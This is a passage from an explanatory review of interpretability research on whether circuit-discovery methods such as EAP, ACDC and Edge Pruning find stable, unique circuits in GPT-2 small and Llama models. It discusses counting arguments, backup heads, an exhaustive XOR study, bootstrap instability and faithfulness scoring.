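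The three edges also behave oddly in the full model. Removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The edges form a chain, so removing one should already stop whatever the chain carries, and it's unclear why removing a second lowers accuracy so much more.

When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they could not find a circuit more than 80 percent accurate on the usual mixture of name orders, but they could find accurate circuits for each order separately. They conclude that the three edges seem essential only when researchers treat both orders as one task.

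Here the choice of behavior determines whether a part looks necessary. The new circuits for the two single-order tasks may also be solving an easier problem, rather than solving the original one differently. If the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying that name, without detecting which name repeats.

### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each edge contributes a fixed amount to each output on each prompt, and that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. They then divide the range of possible effects into small boxes of width δ. If there are more possible circuits than boxes, two circuits must fall in the same box, so their effects differ by at most δ on any output. If there are far more circuits than boxes, some box must contain two circuits with few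 edges in common.

The argument depends on three assumptions:

- **Additivity.** Each edge adds its contribution to the residual stream. This ignores the normalization layers in real transformers.
- **Local linearity.** The circuit's effect on the output is close to the sum of its edges' separate effects.
- **A safe margin.** On every prompt, the full model's preferred answer leads by at least γ, and restricting the model to a circuit changes no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2. If the lead is 3 and no logit changes by more than 1, the same answer still leads by at least 1.

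Chen and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but the third, that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's, nearly assumes the conclusion. Two circuits in one box resemble each other, but neither necessarily resembles the full model, so the proof relies on this assumption to show that they are faithful. Both this assumption and linearity are strong for circuits that lose 96 percent of their edges.

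The counting argument also gives no guarantee when the behavior is measured on enough prompts. The proof counts one removable edge for each attention head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Its bound on the number of boxes is at least 2ᴰ, where D is the number of prompts times the number of outputs measured on each. With 100 prompts and two names, D is 200, so the bound exceeds the number of circuits and doesn't guarantee that any two share a box. There may still be many faithful circuits, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

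### Backup parts

Redundancy in language models was already known. Besides Wang and colleagues' backup name movers, researchers have described a "hydra effect", in which one part of a model compensates for the loss of another. Chen and colleagues reply that their alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, whereas backup parts do little until something disables the main ones.

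Their experiments don't establish this. Testing one circuit means switching off nearly all of the other, which is when backup parts would take over. They also measured accuracy after removing a circuit and keeping everything else. Without the first indirect-object circuit, the model was 46.2 percent accurate, slightly worse than guessing, though it kept 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either both circuits need the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when left on. Either way, the model doesn't have two complete mechanisms that can each work without the other.

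A learned circuit may also do something the intact model doesn't do, and the three-edge circuit looks like an example. The search chooses among an enormous number of subgraphs and keeps one that gives the right answers, much as training keeps weights that do. A useful control would be to search for circuits that give the wrong name. If these were just as easy to find, a circuit's ability to perform the task in isolation would be weak evidence of how the model performs it.

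In another of the paper's experiments, the overlap between circuits depended on what the search had to reproduce. Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, gave indirect-object circuits with an overlap as low as 0.06 when the search rewarded only the right name. The lowest overlap was 0.34 when the search had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues regard the greater stability as only apparent. A simpler reading is that many subgraphs can choose between two names, but fewer can reproduce the model's probabilities. An explanation of the model should meet the stricter standard, although circuits that meet it can still differ considerably.

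### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers can test every subgraph of a small enough network, though not of GPT-2 small. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

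First, they tested every circuit and tried to interpret the ones that worked by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to the neurons. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and 25 interpretations that matched the neurons' activity exactly.

Second, they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested each algorithm by changing one of its intermediate values, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 ways to map the steps onto the network that passed this test perfectly.

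Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria can't single out one explanation even with complete information. This bears on the disagreement between Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who expect one ideal explanation once the data are fixed, and Williams and colleagues, who don't. The tests researchers use don't give a unique answer, at least in this network, though stricter tests might. Méloux and colleagues discuss both adding criteria and accepting any explanation that supports prediction and control.

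The figure of 85 may overstate the variety, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. The two algorithms are a more serious problem, since they describe different intermediate steps and both pass the test.

### New samples, new wordings and new settings

Researchers estimate the importance of each edge in a language model from a limited sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the resulting circuits vary. The study applies EAP and its variants to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt.

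For GPT-2 small, they also computed the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. This variation comes from the model and the prompts, since the effects were not approximated. EAP's estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average.

They then found circuits from altered datasets and compared each pair. "Circuit error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

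| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Redrawing examples changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. This is probably partly because the redrawing method, bootstrapping, picks examples at random and allows repeats, so each new dataset contains only about 63 percent of the original examples. The averages also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Even so, a researcher who saw an overlap of 0.8 between the circuits for two wordings could not attribute the difference to the wording, since new data in the same wording produced just as large a difference. This doubt does not apply to the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small, whose circuits differed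 far more.

Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues varied how they estimated the scores, how they combined them across examples, and what they patched in. They compared each resulting circuit with the most typical circuit for the task. The lowest overlap was 0.09 for the year task and 0.07 for the indirect-object task.

Those figures come from tiny circuits. For indirect objects, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges, and an overlap of 0.07 means that a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit shared one edge. The circuits also explained the model poorly: their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69 percent of the indirect-object prompts and 73 percent of the agreement prompts. It's unsurprising that different methods find different circuits when those circuits explain so little, and the result may not hold for larger,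 more faithful ones.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the problem in the XOR network. More examples or better estimates might make circuits more stable, but they can't help if several explanations would pass the tests even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues measure instability but don't claim to show which cause is responsible. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets, and their own average was 0.56.

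### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If a search returns many circuits, researchers need a way to choose among them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores are a good way to choose. They ran four discovery methods 30 times each, with 100 new prompts per run, and made all the circuits for a task the same size.

On the indirect-object task, EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method called Edge-SP each returned 30 different circuits in 30 runs. Each circuit had 963 edges, and two circuits counted as different if even one edge differed. Coarser units make results more repeatable. On an acronym-completion task, where the circuits consisted of eight whole attention heads, EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC each returned only four to six different circuits.

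Geng and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to score how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, or a correct answer on the year task. Across four tasks in trained language models, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the discovery method. It was worse by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is expected, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer, while a larger change elsewhere can leave the answer the same.

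The choice of output measure made little difference. Pooled over the methods, the error rate was 18.0 percent with Kullback–Leibler divergence, 16.4 percent with logit differences and 17.6 percent with probability differences. In these tests, activity outside the circuit was replaced with activity from other prompts. The choice of replacement mattered more. When Geng and colleagues instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the worse circuit got the better divergence score in 38 to 44 percent of pairs. Chen and colleagues also use zeros in their main experiments, although they judge circuits by accuracy.

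Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion". A circuit's components normally receive signals from the whole model, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit can therefore score well because it tolerates the replacements, not because it reproduces the model's behavior. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits for 100 clear errors. This reversed the wrong preference in 96 cases, and in 60 of these, restoring about 5 percent of the signal groups was enough.

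The reversals held on new prompts, so they were not specific to the prompts used in the search. But the researchers tried up to 50 combinations of signals per case, and the same procedure might also reverse many correct preferences. The result would be easier to interpret if we knew how often that happens. As they acknowledge, they judge whether a circuit is better only by its answers, and a circuit can give the right answers by the wrong mechanism.

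### Averaging over paraphrases

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make circuit discovery more consistent by removing the corrupted prompt. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, generates five paraphrases of each example and averages the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It then finds the few directions that account for 95 percent of the variation in these averages, separately for the attention heads and the MLP weights in each layer. A component ranks highly if it contributes a lot to those directions and if the gradients in its part of the layer point the same way across examples.

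On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the rankings identified important heads about as well as those from EAP and its variants. On the indirect-object task, the top ten heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' original circuit, as did the top ten from EAP-IG.

Neither result shows that the method is more repeatable. Testing this would require running the method on new examples or new paraphrases and comparing the rankings, but the main experiments measure how well one ranking predicts the effects of patching. The method also ranks only 168 heads and MLP weight matrices, so it can't address disagreements about edges.

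Dropping the corrupted prompt removes one arbitrary choice, but researchers must now decide what counts as a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft the paraphrase templates and then checked them by hand. On the indirect-object task, the difference between the gradients for two paraphrases of one example was 57 percent as large as the difference between the averaged gradients for two different examples. Averaging over paraphrases reduces this variation, which helps if the variation is noise. But if the model uses different mechanisms for different wordings, as the agreement templates suggest, the average will blend them.

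### Telling the sources of variation apart

Circuits found for one task can differ because of the examples, the measuring procedure, or real redundancy in the model. Researchers can estimate the effect of the examples by drawing a new sample and keeping everything else fixed. Using more examples should make the average more stable, but prompts will still differ from one another, as they did even in exact measurements. If those differences follow a pattern, such as varying with name order, the dataset may contain more than one behavior.

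Researchers can isolate the effect of the measuring procedure by keeping the examples fixed and changing something that should not matter. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with the same model and threshold but changed the order in which it tested the attention heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, so the others depended on an arbitrary order. Changing the attribution method can matter even more. The average overlap between EAP-IG and RelP was 0.23.

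Redundancy might explain why an arbitrary ordering matters, since ACDC can drop either of two edges that do the same job. But variation between circuits can't establish redundancy, because edges with almost no effect would also appear in some circuits and not others. To test for redundancy, researchers have to disable one candidate mechanism in the full model. If the behavior survives, they can check whether the other mechanism was already contributing or is a backup that became active only afterward. The behavior survived when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, but the heads that took over were mostly backups. By contrast, removing either of the two circuits with 4.1 percent overlap reduces the model to chance performance.
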